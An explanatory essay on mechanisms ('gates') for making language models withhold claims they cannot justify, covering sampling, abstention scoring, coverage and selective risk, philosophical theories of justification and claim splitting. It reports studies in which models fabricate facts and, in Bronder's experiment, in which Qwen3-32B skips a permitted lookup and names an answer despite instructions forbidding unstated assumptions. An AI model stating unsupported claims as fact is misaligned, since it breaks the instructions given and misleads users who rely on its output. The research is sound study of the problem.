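# Requiring AI systems to withhold claims they cannot justify

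## What would a rule against unjustified claims ask of a language model?

A large language model is the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask it questions in ordinary language and it answers in fluent prose, some of which is false or unsupported. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) cites a public database that by mid-2026 listed more than 1,400 court rulings on legal filings with AI-invented content.

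A rule against unjustified claims would require a model to state a claim only if it can justify it, and otherwise to stay silent or say that it does not know. A claim here is any statement in the model's output that presents something as true of the world. Engineers have built many partial versions of this rule, which test different things, partly because nobody has settled what would count as justification for a program that writes text.

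### How a model produces text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far (the question, plus whatever it has already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, give the arithmetic. The model assigns each candidate token δ a raw score z, and the probability of that token is

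$$P_\delta = \frac{\exp(z_\delta/T)}{\sum_{\delta'} \exp(z_{\delta'}/T)}$$

The operator sets T, the "temperature". Raising it evens out the probabilities, so the software picks unlikely tokens more often, while lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The software usually discards the least likely tokens and draws at random from the rest.

Fingscheidt and colleagues asked a small open model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. With loose sampling, the model wrote "Ocker", which is not a river. When they allowed only tokens with a probability of at least 6%, it wrote "Oste", a real river in the region. At 15%, it wrote that the river is the Oder and then, in the same sentence, that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They interpret this last reply as a trend towards truthfulness, because always choosing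 the most likely token minimises the probability of error. This interpretation is doubtful because that argument applies to one token at a time, and the loosest setting was one letter off the right answer while both stricter settings produced the wrong river.

No step in this loop compares the sentence with the world or with a document. Training does not supply the comparison either. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, a model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and the statements in that text are not labeled true or false. A bad token also affects every later one, because it becomes part of the input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how a long answer can drift into coherent but unsupported claims while each step stays fluent. Many current systems search the web or run other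 software before they answer. The results go into the input and change the probabilities, often for the better, but the model still draws tokens in the same way.

The resulting errors are usually called hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the term for confident, plausible falsehoods and report that these persist even in state-of-the-art models. In one of OpenAI's examples, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong.

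*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces a shift in the meaning of "hallucination" from "not grounded in the source text" to "factually wrong". A true sentence that appears nowhere in the source is a hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* still mixes the two senses, defining a hallucination as a false claim and explaining "false", in brackets, as unsupported by reliable external sources. A rule about justification must distinguish false claims from unsupported ones, because it would also stop true sentences that the model had no grounds to write.

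### The parts of a gate

Any mechanism that enforces the rule is a gate that tests each claim, lets it through if it passes, and otherwise removes, weakens or replaces it. To build one, a designer has to decide what counts as a single claim, what test to run, what score is good enough, and what happens to a claim that fails.

VERITYGATE checks claims in one narrow task, where a conventional optimisation program works out which credit cards suit a customer's spending and a language model explains the choice. The model must submit its claims as a list and declare the evidence, names and numbers on which each one rests. The software then checks mechanically that the cited evidence exists, that the names are on an approved list, that the numbers match the program's figures character for character, and that the evidence is of the type required for that kind of claim. It returns failed claims to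 the model with the specific errors for one rewrite, and deletes any that still fail.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, 47.9% of claims failed before the rewrite and 45.7% after it. These figures don't measure how many claims were false, because the checker rejects "2400.0" where the record has "2400.00" and never inspects a number that appears in a claim's wording but not in the declared list. Gupta also stresses that the gate only filters out fabrications before the customer sees them and doesn't stop the model from producing them.

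A test can have more than two outcomes. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which concerns systems that fetch documents before answering, separates claims into those the documents support, those they contradict, and "ungrounded" claims, which the documents are insufficient to settle. A designer might want to delete contradicted claims but only soften ungrounded ones, since these may still be true.

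Most tests return a score, and the threshold is the score that a claim must reach. Where to put it depends on how bad a mistake is. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, make the dependence exact with a scoring rule. For a threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

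$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

so it beats silence only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85, which means that one error wipes out the gain from between five and six correct answers. All this presupposes a trustworthy estimate of p, and the scoring rule does nothing to provide one.

What a system does with a failed claim matters because the claims in an answer depend on one another. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) takes a drastic approach with models that describe images. Its gate keeps the first sentence without checking it, so that the reply is never empty. At the first later sentence that fails, the gate discards that sentence and everything after it, including any sound sentences, because what follows may depend on the rejected content. Milder gates change "does" to "may", replace the claim with "I don't know",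 or hold the answer until a person has looked at it. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the term "partial abstention" for a reply that both declines and answers, in which the model writes that it can't answer the question and then guesses what the answer might be.

### Where a gate can sit

A developer can train the gate into the model itself. Wen and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained the model further on the result. This changes the model's tendency to answer without adding a separate component to inspect.

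The easiest place to put such a rule is in the instructions that the model receives with the question, but this is unreliable because the effect depends on the model. *EviScope* (2026) tested an instruction of this kind by removing the evidence that a question needed or by supplying conflicting evidence. On Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the instruction left accuracy unchanged at 0.738, while the score for sensitivity to missing evidence fell from 0.750 to 0.150. A Llama model given the instruction correctly abstained in 90% of the cases with missing evidence, but answered in 77.5% of the cases with conflicting evidence. Gemini did well on both.

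A third option is a checker that reviews the model's draft before the user sees it, as in VERITYGATE. The checker does not change the model, and its operator can adjust or replace the checker without retraining anything.

Finally, an industry body or a government could set a standard. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes bodies that certify systems and others that rule on disputed statements. A developer would still have to use one of the other means to meet the standard.

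### True, believed, justified, harmless

People who want models to "stop making things up" may be after any of four things, and a gate that secures one can miss the others. Evans and colleagues define three properties of a system, where S is any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

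A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. Evans and colleagues point out that if training rewards a falsehood, a system can stay honest by coming to believe it. In 2021, they also thought it was unclear what beliefs anyone could ascribe to the models of the day, and they preferred truthfulness as a target partly because it avoids that question.

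A rule against unjustified claims requires that a system state S only if it is justified in stating S. What justification means for a model is disputed, and philosophers have rival theories of it even for people. On any ordinary understanding, though, a claim can be justified but false, or true but unjustified.

A justified claim can be false. For example, an assistant might read on a pharmacy's official page that it closes at eight o'clock and immediately tell a customer so, when a burst pipe had forced the pharmacist to close ten minutes earlier. Evans and colleagues would not penalise the assistant, because they consider blame unfair if all the information pointed towards a statement when the system made it. They base a standard of negligence on this idea.

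*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports an experiment in which some unjustified claims turned out to be true. Models received small tables of five candidates with one decisive entry missing. The instructions defined a missing entry as "unknown", prohibited unstated assumptions, and offered one call to a tool that would fetch the value. Qwen3-32B skipped the call and named a candidate anyway in 33 of 512 replies, while Gemma 4, the other model, called the tool every time. In a separate set of 64 cases, 21 replies contained an unsupported answer, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. A rule against unjustified claims would prohibit all 21 answers, but a check for correctness alone would have passed the eleven that were right. The tasks were artificial, so these counts don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

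The fourth demand is that a model refuse harmful requests. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as "abstention", and they score a request and its answer on whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether the exchange fits human values. The last criterion has little to do with whether a claim is justified. Accurate, well-sourced instructions for making a nerve agent are justified, but a developer will still want the model to refuse to give them. Abstention in the narrower sense covers only cases where the model lacks evidence, such as a harmless question about the height of an obscure medieval bishop.

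### Coverage and selective risk

A system that never states anything is truthful and honest by the definitions above, as Evans and colleagues note, and it never makes an unjustified claim either. Measuring a gate therefore takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers (or of claims it keeps). Selective risk is the share of those answers or claims that are wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. A gate with a moderate threshold withholds four answers, two wrong and two right. A stricter threshold lets only three answers through.

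| Gate | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The moderate gate prevented two errors but also withheld two good answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this the fundamental trade-off, in which a more selective system can reach a lower risk but answers fewer questions.

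The trade-off between coverage and selective risk holds for a given test, but a better test can improve both. Terven and colleagues compared two ways of scoring Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions. Replacing the model's own calibrated confidence with a separately trained selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the same selector did worse under their scoring rule than withholding every answer.

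It is unwise to look at abstention alone, because a model that often abstains can still get most of its answers wrong. In figures OpenAI published in 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the hard factual questions in a test, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its coverage was therefore 48%, and its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 54%. The older o4-mini almost never abstained and had a selective risk of 76%, so gpt-5-thinking-mini was plainly the better model to rely on.

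Selective risk counts false answers but not unjustified ones. In Bronder's 64 cases, 54 answers were correct but only 43 had support, so the eleven correct but unsupported answers would count as successes. Coverage can also mislead when it is measured per claim. In Gupta's tests, the older model GPT-4o-mini had a larger share of its claims accepted without the detailed evidence than with it (26.1% against 19.7%), because it wrote shorter and safer explanations. However, the customer got fewer accepted claims per explanation (1.29 against 1.60).

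### One answer in five sentences

Gates are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same text. The answer below is a constructed example, not a model's output. It responds to someone who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back.

- (a) Ibuprofen is a common painkiller that also reduces inflammation.
- (b) Regular use of ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril on blood pressure.
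- (c) This happens in 23% of people who take both drugs.
- (d) So your blood pressure may read higher than usual if you take ibuprofen every day this week.
- (e) Ask a pharmacist before you combine them.

Sentence (a) is common knowledge, and (b) describes a documented interaction. The percentage in (c) was made up for this example. Sentence (d) is a conclusion drawn from (b), and (e) is advice. Each kind of gate will treat these five sentences differently.

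## What could "justified" mean for text that a model generates?

Philosophers who study justification mostly ask what makes a person's belief justified. A designer can turn their answers into gates by replacing the belief with a claim in the model's output and working out what software would have to check. Suppose the system answering the ibuprofen question first fetched the patient leaflet for lisinopril, which contains a warning that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect, but no percentage and no description of ibuprofen. Each of four theories then leads to its own test. The table omits (e), which is advice.

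| Theory | What the gate checks | (a) painkiller | (b) interaction | (c) 23% | (d) higher reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidentialism | Whether the system's evidence supports the claim | Block | Pass | Block | Pass |
| Reliabilism | Whether the process behind the claim usually yields true ones | Depends on the error rate | Depends on the error rate | Depends on the error rate | Only if (b) passes |
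| Foundationalism | Whether the claim is on a list of basic claims or follows from them | Pass | Pass | Block | Pass |
| Coherentism | Whether the claim fits the other claims | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Evidence

Evidentialism is the view that justification depends only on evidence. In Feldman and Conee's standard formulation (1985), an attitude towards a statement is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has then. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspended judgement, and evenly balanced evidence justifies neither belief nor disbelief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an older and stricter version from W. K. Clifford, that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The theory is easy to turn into a rule for models, with abstention replacing suspended judgement.

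The difficulty is deciding what evidence a model has. If only the text in its input counts, the gate passes (b), which is in the leaflet, and (d), which follows from (b) by ordinary reasoning. It blocks the invented percentage in (c). Because the leaflet doesn't describe ibuprofen, the gate also blocks (a), which nobody disputes.

A designer could defend (a) by counting the training data as evidence too. But Feldman and Conee's formulation concerns the evidence someone has at the time, and when a model answers, it can't consult its training documents and has only the numerical weights that training produced. It is a stretch to say that a model has a page it can neither reproduce nor identify. The documents also contradict one another on many subjects, and one of them may be a forum post that contains the 23% figure.

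### Reliability

People are often in a similar position. Most adults know that ibuprofen is a painkiller but couldn't say where they learned it. Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that such a belief can remain justified after the person has forgotten the original evidence and can no longer defend the belief. On his account, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning are mostly reliable, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

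He adds a condition for reasoning, since even faultless reasoning gives false conclusions from false premises. The reasoning has to be "conditionally reliable", which means that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are, and the premises must be justified. Sentence (d) would therefore pass if (b) has already passed and the model usually reasons well from true statements about drugs, but it would fail if (b) failed.

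Goldman contrasts his theory with those on which justification depends only on the believer's present state, including the usual coherence theories. This matters for a gate because a checker that has only the finished answer can't apply Goldman's test. The sentence would read the same whether the model took (b) from the leaflet or guessed it. The checker needs a record of how the system produced the claim, or an error rate measured in advance.

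Reliabilism is the most favorable of these theories to language models. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models come close to reliabilist justification because they reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established. Hila argues that they still lack reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons. But how reliably a model passes on information is an empirical question, and the answer varies by subject.

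Some philosophers deny that reliability is enough to justify a belief. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts clairvoyance among the theory's main problems, because many people would not call a clairvoyant's beliefs justified even if the power were reliable. A model that produced correct drug doses with no source and no reasoning would be a similar case. That might satisfy a patient, but probably not a hospital that has to explain its decisions.

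### Which error rate?

Only a kind of process can be reliable, because a single event happens once and can't produce truths 80% of the time. But every event belongs to many kinds. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief comes from a visual process, a tree-identifying process, a daytime process and an indoor process, and these differ in reliability. We can't use reliabilism to judge whether her belief is justified until we specify which kind counts.

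The same thing happens with a model's claims. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of several collections. Without any supporting text, it got 27% of the science questions wrong but only 6% of the trivia questions. Sentence (a), about what ibuprofen does, could answer a question in either collection. If a gate allows an error rate of up to 10%, it blocks (a) as a science claim but passes it as trivia, although the sentence and the model are the same. When the model was given a relevant passage, its error rate on science questions fell to 8.5%, so the gate would pass (a) as a science claim made with such a passage.

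Choosing the narrowest class, "this model on this question", doesn't help. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model should give the same answer every time, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%. Goldman noticed that this is true of any process type with only one instance. An answer would then be justified whenever it was true and only then, and the operator would have to know the right answer already to calculate the rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, over many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. A designer could approximate local reliability by asking the question in many wordings, but would still need the right answer to score the replies.

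At the other extreme, the class "everything this model writes" has a single error rate, so the gate would pass every claim or none. Goldman's tentative suggestion favors broad classes like this one. He wanted the relevant processes to be neutral about content, to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. "This model on chemistry" is also defined by content, so his suggestion would exclude it too.

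Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle rather than pick classes case by case. The reliability of the classes must match defensible judgements about which beliefs are justified. And the solution must not covertly rely on some other standard of justification. A gate's designer can meet the first condition by fixing the classes in advance, but the second is harder. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Sentences (b) and (c) differ in a similar way. Both belong to the class of statements about common drugs, and if that class has a low error rate, the gate passes both the documented interaction and the invented 23%.

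The designer could make a separate class for precise percentages without a source, which would probably block (c). But that comes close to testing for evidence, which the third condition is meant to rule out. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". An engineer may still find the approach workable, because insurers also have to choose reference classes and can work with ones that are merely useful. But whoever defines the classes then decides whether many claims are allowed.

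### Where the reasons stop

Someone can always ask what supports a justification. Sentence (b) rests on the leaflet, the leaflet on a regulator's review, the review on clinical trials, and the trials on measurements and statistical methods that someone could also question. Such a chain can go on forever, return to an earlier claim, or stop at something nobody gives a reason for. The regress problem is that none of these outcomes looks satisfactory.

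Foundationalists hold that some stopping points are legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they think basic beliefs are justified without depending on other beliefs, and all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on basic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* mentions that a belief might qualify as basic, for example, because it merely reports a sensation or a memory, or because it comes from a reliable faculty.

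A foundationalist gate would hold a list of basic claims and pass any other claim only if it followed from them. With common knowledge and the leaflet's contents on the list, it passes (a), (b) and (d) and blocks (c), as most people would want. But the list is hard to draw up. The nearest thing a model has to sensation is the text in its input, so "the leaflet contains this warning" is a fair candidate for a basic claim. The user asked about blood pressure, though, and claims about the drug itself follow only with the further claim that the leaflet is accurate, which isn't basic in the same way. If the designer appeals to a reliable faculty instead, someone again has to choose an error rate.

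Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs, without any need for basic beliefs. A coherentist gate compares the claims in an answer with one another. It would pass all four, including (c), because the invented percentage contradicts nothing and fits with (b). The main dispute about coherentism is whether this kind of agreement can justify anything. *The Structure of Justification* finds that the need to connect justification with truth causes problems for both coherentism and infinitism, the view that the chain of reasons may continue without end. Foundationalists who try to build in such a connection have trouble classing the right beliefs as justified.

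In real gates, the chain of justification stops at a point that a person chose. VERITYGATE, the checker for credit-card explanations, stops at the optimisation program's figures and an approved list of names because Gupta designed it that way. If the customer's spending record contains a mistake, the gate will pass an explanation that repeats it exactly. In Bronder's experiments with incomplete tables, the chain stopped at whatever value the tool returned. When a system searches the web, the company that runs it decides which sites to trust.

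The choice of a stopping point need not be arbitrary. There are good reasons to stop at a leaflet that a medicines regulator has approved rather than at a forum post. But those reasons are not part of the gate, and a user who sees only a "verified" label cannot examine them.

### Does a model have beliefs to justify?

So far, "claim" has stood in for "belief", though it is not obvious that a model believes anything. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, rewrote five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that researchers could apply them to language models. They count a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. Their version of the traditional definition, knowledge as justified true belief, says that a model M knows a statement p if and only if

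- p is true,
- M believes p, and
- M, or its inference that p, is partially interpretable.

Fierro and colleagues understand the third condition, which takes the place of justification, to mean that the model can provide a rationale for p, possibly by makeshift methods. Researchers might trace p to training documents, or the model might write out its reasoning or cite sources. But if researchers traced the 23% to a forum post, they would know why the model wrote it, and the claim would still lack support. The paper's practical test is stricter. It requires either training data that states p unambiguously or sound reasoning from propositions that are already established. The regress problem then returns, because those propositions must have been established somehow too.

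In a small demonstration, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under one of the five definitions, a model knows p only if it believes everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it. Llama did not know that platypuses are mammals by that definition, but it did by the justified-true-belief definition, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain step by step. The contradiction is weaker evidence against knowledge than it seems, because people who know all about platypuses will still say that mammals don't lay eggs, and nobody believes every logical consequence of their beliefs.

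Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said language models do not currently know things and 11% said they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people in both groups accepted that models could know things in theory.

Kim and colleagues treated belief as a matter of degree and tested whether evidence changes a model's confidence in the way it should. Their standard comes from Bayesian epistemology, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities. If H is a hypothesis, E some evidence and θ the background information, E confirms H when

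$$P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$$

It disconfirms H when the inequality is reversed, and it is irrelevant when the two sides are equal. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on their own, then repeated them with different kinds of passages. These were the original supporting passage, one rewritten to conflict with it, one taken from another question, and a "coincidental" one in which the right answer came from a guess or a vague memory. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, reading its token probabilities, and sampling repeated answers. The figures below are for GPT-4o on science questions and use the model's stated confidence.

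| Passage supplied | Average confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| From another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Coincidental | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. The passage from another question lowered it, although irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. With the coincidental passage, accuracy rose by 15 points, which suggests that the model often adopted an answer whose only stated basis was a guess. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense.

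The study's results for conflicting evidence are hard to interpret because it averaged each model's confidence in whatever answer the model gave. When GPT-3.5 received false working for mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93.1%. The model may have accepted the false working and become confident in a new answer, which the Bayesian rule allows. The study also had no human comparison group, and both models it tested are now old.

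A gate could use the method by removing the leaflet and checking whether the model's confidence in (b) drops. This would penalise a model that had learned about the interaction in training, because its confidence would hardly change.

### A certificate of warrant

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, avoid the question of belief by treating justification, which they call warrant, as a property of a recommendation. Their "reliance certificate" applies to choices between two options where nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose the person taking lisinopril asks whether ibuprofen or paracetamol would be better for a sore back, and the model picks paracetamol. Software then puts further questions to the model in four tiers:

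- Tier 0 repeats the same question.
- Tier 1 changes the presentation but not the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- Tier 2 narrows the situation, perhaps to people over 70 who take lisinopril.
- Tier 3 broadens the situation or moves to a related one, such as people who take a different drug for blood pressure.

If the model reverses its choice in tier 0 or tier 1, the recommendation gets "No Warrant". A first reversal in tier 2 gives it "Conditional Warrant", and a first reversal in tier 3 gives it "Basic Warrant". If the model keeps its choice through every question, the recommendation gets "Strong Warrant".

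Vardi and Sedoc define these categories by whether a recommendation has support in all "reasonable" variations of the situation, and they deliberately leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined. In the example, the recommendation should reverse for people who are allergic to paracetamol. If restricting the question to those people counts as a reasonable variation, the advice can never rise above Conditional Warrant, and the same would be true of almost any advice about medicines. Vardi and Sedoc do require that someone decide whether a variation is reasonable independently of whether the recommendation has support under it.

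They tested the certificate on seven models with 100 questions about everyday and professional choices. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol received No Warrant on 25 questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 81. They also put the questions to 63 people, with about 21 answering each one. For six of the seven models, certificates tended to be stronger on questions where people agreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. On 40 separate questions whose categories experts had fixed or checked beforehand, the certificate matched the intended category between 30% and 60% of the time, depending on the model.

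The certificate catches unstable answers that stated confidence misses. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue. Two models answered with 100% stated confidence, then reversed their answers when the software repeated or rephrased the question.

But none of the four tiers depends on evidence about the world. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. Agreement among people is also a weak safeguard, because people can share a mistake. When asked whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, the human respondents split almost evenly, while both Claude models in the study earned Strong Warrant. Only measurements of energy use could show whether the models had grounds for their choice. A model that had picked up the 23% in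 sentence (c) during training might well repeat the figure however anyone phrased the question.

### Rules for speakers without beliefs

Philosophers also disagree about what entitles a person to say something. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argued that a single rule governs assertion, which is that people should assert only what they know. He pointed out that people challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", and that it sounds wrong to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), proposed a weaker rule. A person should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. She describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher's assertion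 is proper, even though she doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it.

The two rules differ on the assistant that gave a pharmacy's closing time from the shop's official page, unaware that a burst pipe had closed it early. A person who did the same would have broken Williamson's rule, though blamelessly, but not Lackey's. A regulator who adopted Williamson's rule would count every false claim as a breach, while one who adopted Lackey's would have to examine what grounds the speaker had.

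It's unclear whether either rule can apply to a model. On most accounts, knowing something involves believing it. If a model has no beliefs, it knows nothing, and Williamson's rule would prohibit every claim it makes. In Fierro and colleagues' adaptation of his theory, a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" includes. On one reading, that means everything it outputs, so the rule would prohibit nothing. They advise against this reading because it removes the difference between stating something and knowing it. The reading also conflicts with Williamson's view that people can know only what is true.

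Lackey's rule looks more promising, since the teacher in her example does not believe what she asserts. But the teacher understands the evidence and speaks because of it, and it is disputed whether a model does either. Even with people, it is hard to tell whether someone acted on a reason or merely had it. A sceptic can go further and argue that models assert nothing, because assertion means taking responsibility for what one says. If so, neither rule applies to models, and users are mistaken when they treat model output as testimony.

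Defenders of a rule for models can reply that such a rule can apply to something that has no beliefs. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but passengers can still complain that the company had no grounds for printing a departure at 8.15. Evans and colleagues' standard of truthfulness already applies only to statements. A similar rule for justification might allow a system to display a claim only if the material available to the system would make it reasonable for a competent reader to believe the claim. This keeps only the first half of Lackey's rule.

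The rule could also bind the developer, whose employees have beliefs and can examine evidence. Hila proposes norms at several levels, from guidance for individual users to binding constraints that organisations or legislatures would impose. However, a developer's employees never see most of the answers that their system gives. At best, they know that it is usually right about claims of a certain kind, so their justification for any single claim is an error rate. To know which error rate applies to sentence (c), they still have to decide whether to class it with facts about common drugs or with percentages that have no source.

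## Which sentences count as claims that need justifying?

A gate tests claims one at a time, so software must first split a model's paragraphs into units. The usual method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which grades biographies written by chatbots. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* therefore splits the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. On biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. Both systems are long out of date, but much later work still uses the atomic fact as its unit.

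### From paragraph to claims

Most later systems work similarly. Software splits the answer into sentences, then a language model breaks each sentence into single facts and restores any context a fact needs to stand alone. In (c), "This happens in 23% of people who take both drugs", the model has to replace "this" with the weakening of lisinopril by ibuprofen. Finally, the system drops anything nobody could check, such as the advice in (e) to ask a pharmacist.

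*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a more careful version called Claimify. It first drops uncheckable material. If only part of a sentence is checkable, it keeps that part. For example, it would keep the number of stars on the American flag but not the word "iconic". It also looks for ambiguity. A checker can't verify "They will update the policy next year" without knowing who "they" are. If readers would probably disagree about a sentence's meaning even with the context, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

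Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They used GPT-4o both to run the splitters and to grade them.

| Splitter | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable details that it extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

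VeriScore extracted little more than half of the details, which makes its accuracy less impressive. A gate can't test details that the splitter misses, so even with Claimify, about one checkable detail in eight would pass through untested.

In fact-checking, discarding a sentence only means leaving it unchecked, but a gate has to either show it or withhold it. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the Copilot sentences. Showing all the others would leave over a third of sentences untested, while withholding them would delete harmless questions and advice. The annotators also had trouble deciding which sentences contained a claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one.

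### Where to cut

Suppose a gate again checks the ibuprofen answer against the lisinopril leaflet, which gives no percentage. One splitter treats each sentence as a single claim, and another treats every detail as a separate claim.

| Sentence | Kept whole | Cut finely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b) | "Regular use of ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril": pass | "Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril": pass. "The weakening comes from regular use": fail |
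| (c) | "Ibuprofen weakens the effect of lisinopril in 23% of people who take both": fail | "Ibuprofen weakens the effect of lisinopril in some people who take both": pass. "The share is 23%": fail |

Either split is acceptable, but the fine split is stricter with (b), because the leaflet doesn't mention regular use. It is more lenient with (c), because it keeps the sound part of a sentence that contains an invented number.

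Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York divides into one claim about each state, but someone could keep splitting until they reached "California exists". Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several splitters on the same chatbot-written biographies. Counting only claims the text really made, one splitter produced an average of 20.0 per biography and another produced 42.3. The same texts also received different FActScores depending on the splitter.

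Splitting a text into very small claims can also remove the context that makes a claim false. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Evidence about another Ann Jansson can support the claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" on its own. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this, but the evidence then has to confirm each added detail too. Gunjal and Durrett tested how often added context causes this problem on 812 claims from ChatGPT, using artificial evidence that supported the original claim but not the added context. With a loose instruction to add context, 13.4% of the claims went from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with a stricter instruction.

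*TriQua* (2026) proposes partial scores, so that a claim with a wrong year still gets credit for the parts that are right. This is a fairer way to grade, but a gate would still have to either show or withhold a claim that is partly right.

### What splitting adds and what it costs

The splitter is usually a language model and can make errors, but these seem to be rare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that, of 410 extracted claims checked, only one misstated the text, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns answers about veterinary medicine, reports mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 segments.

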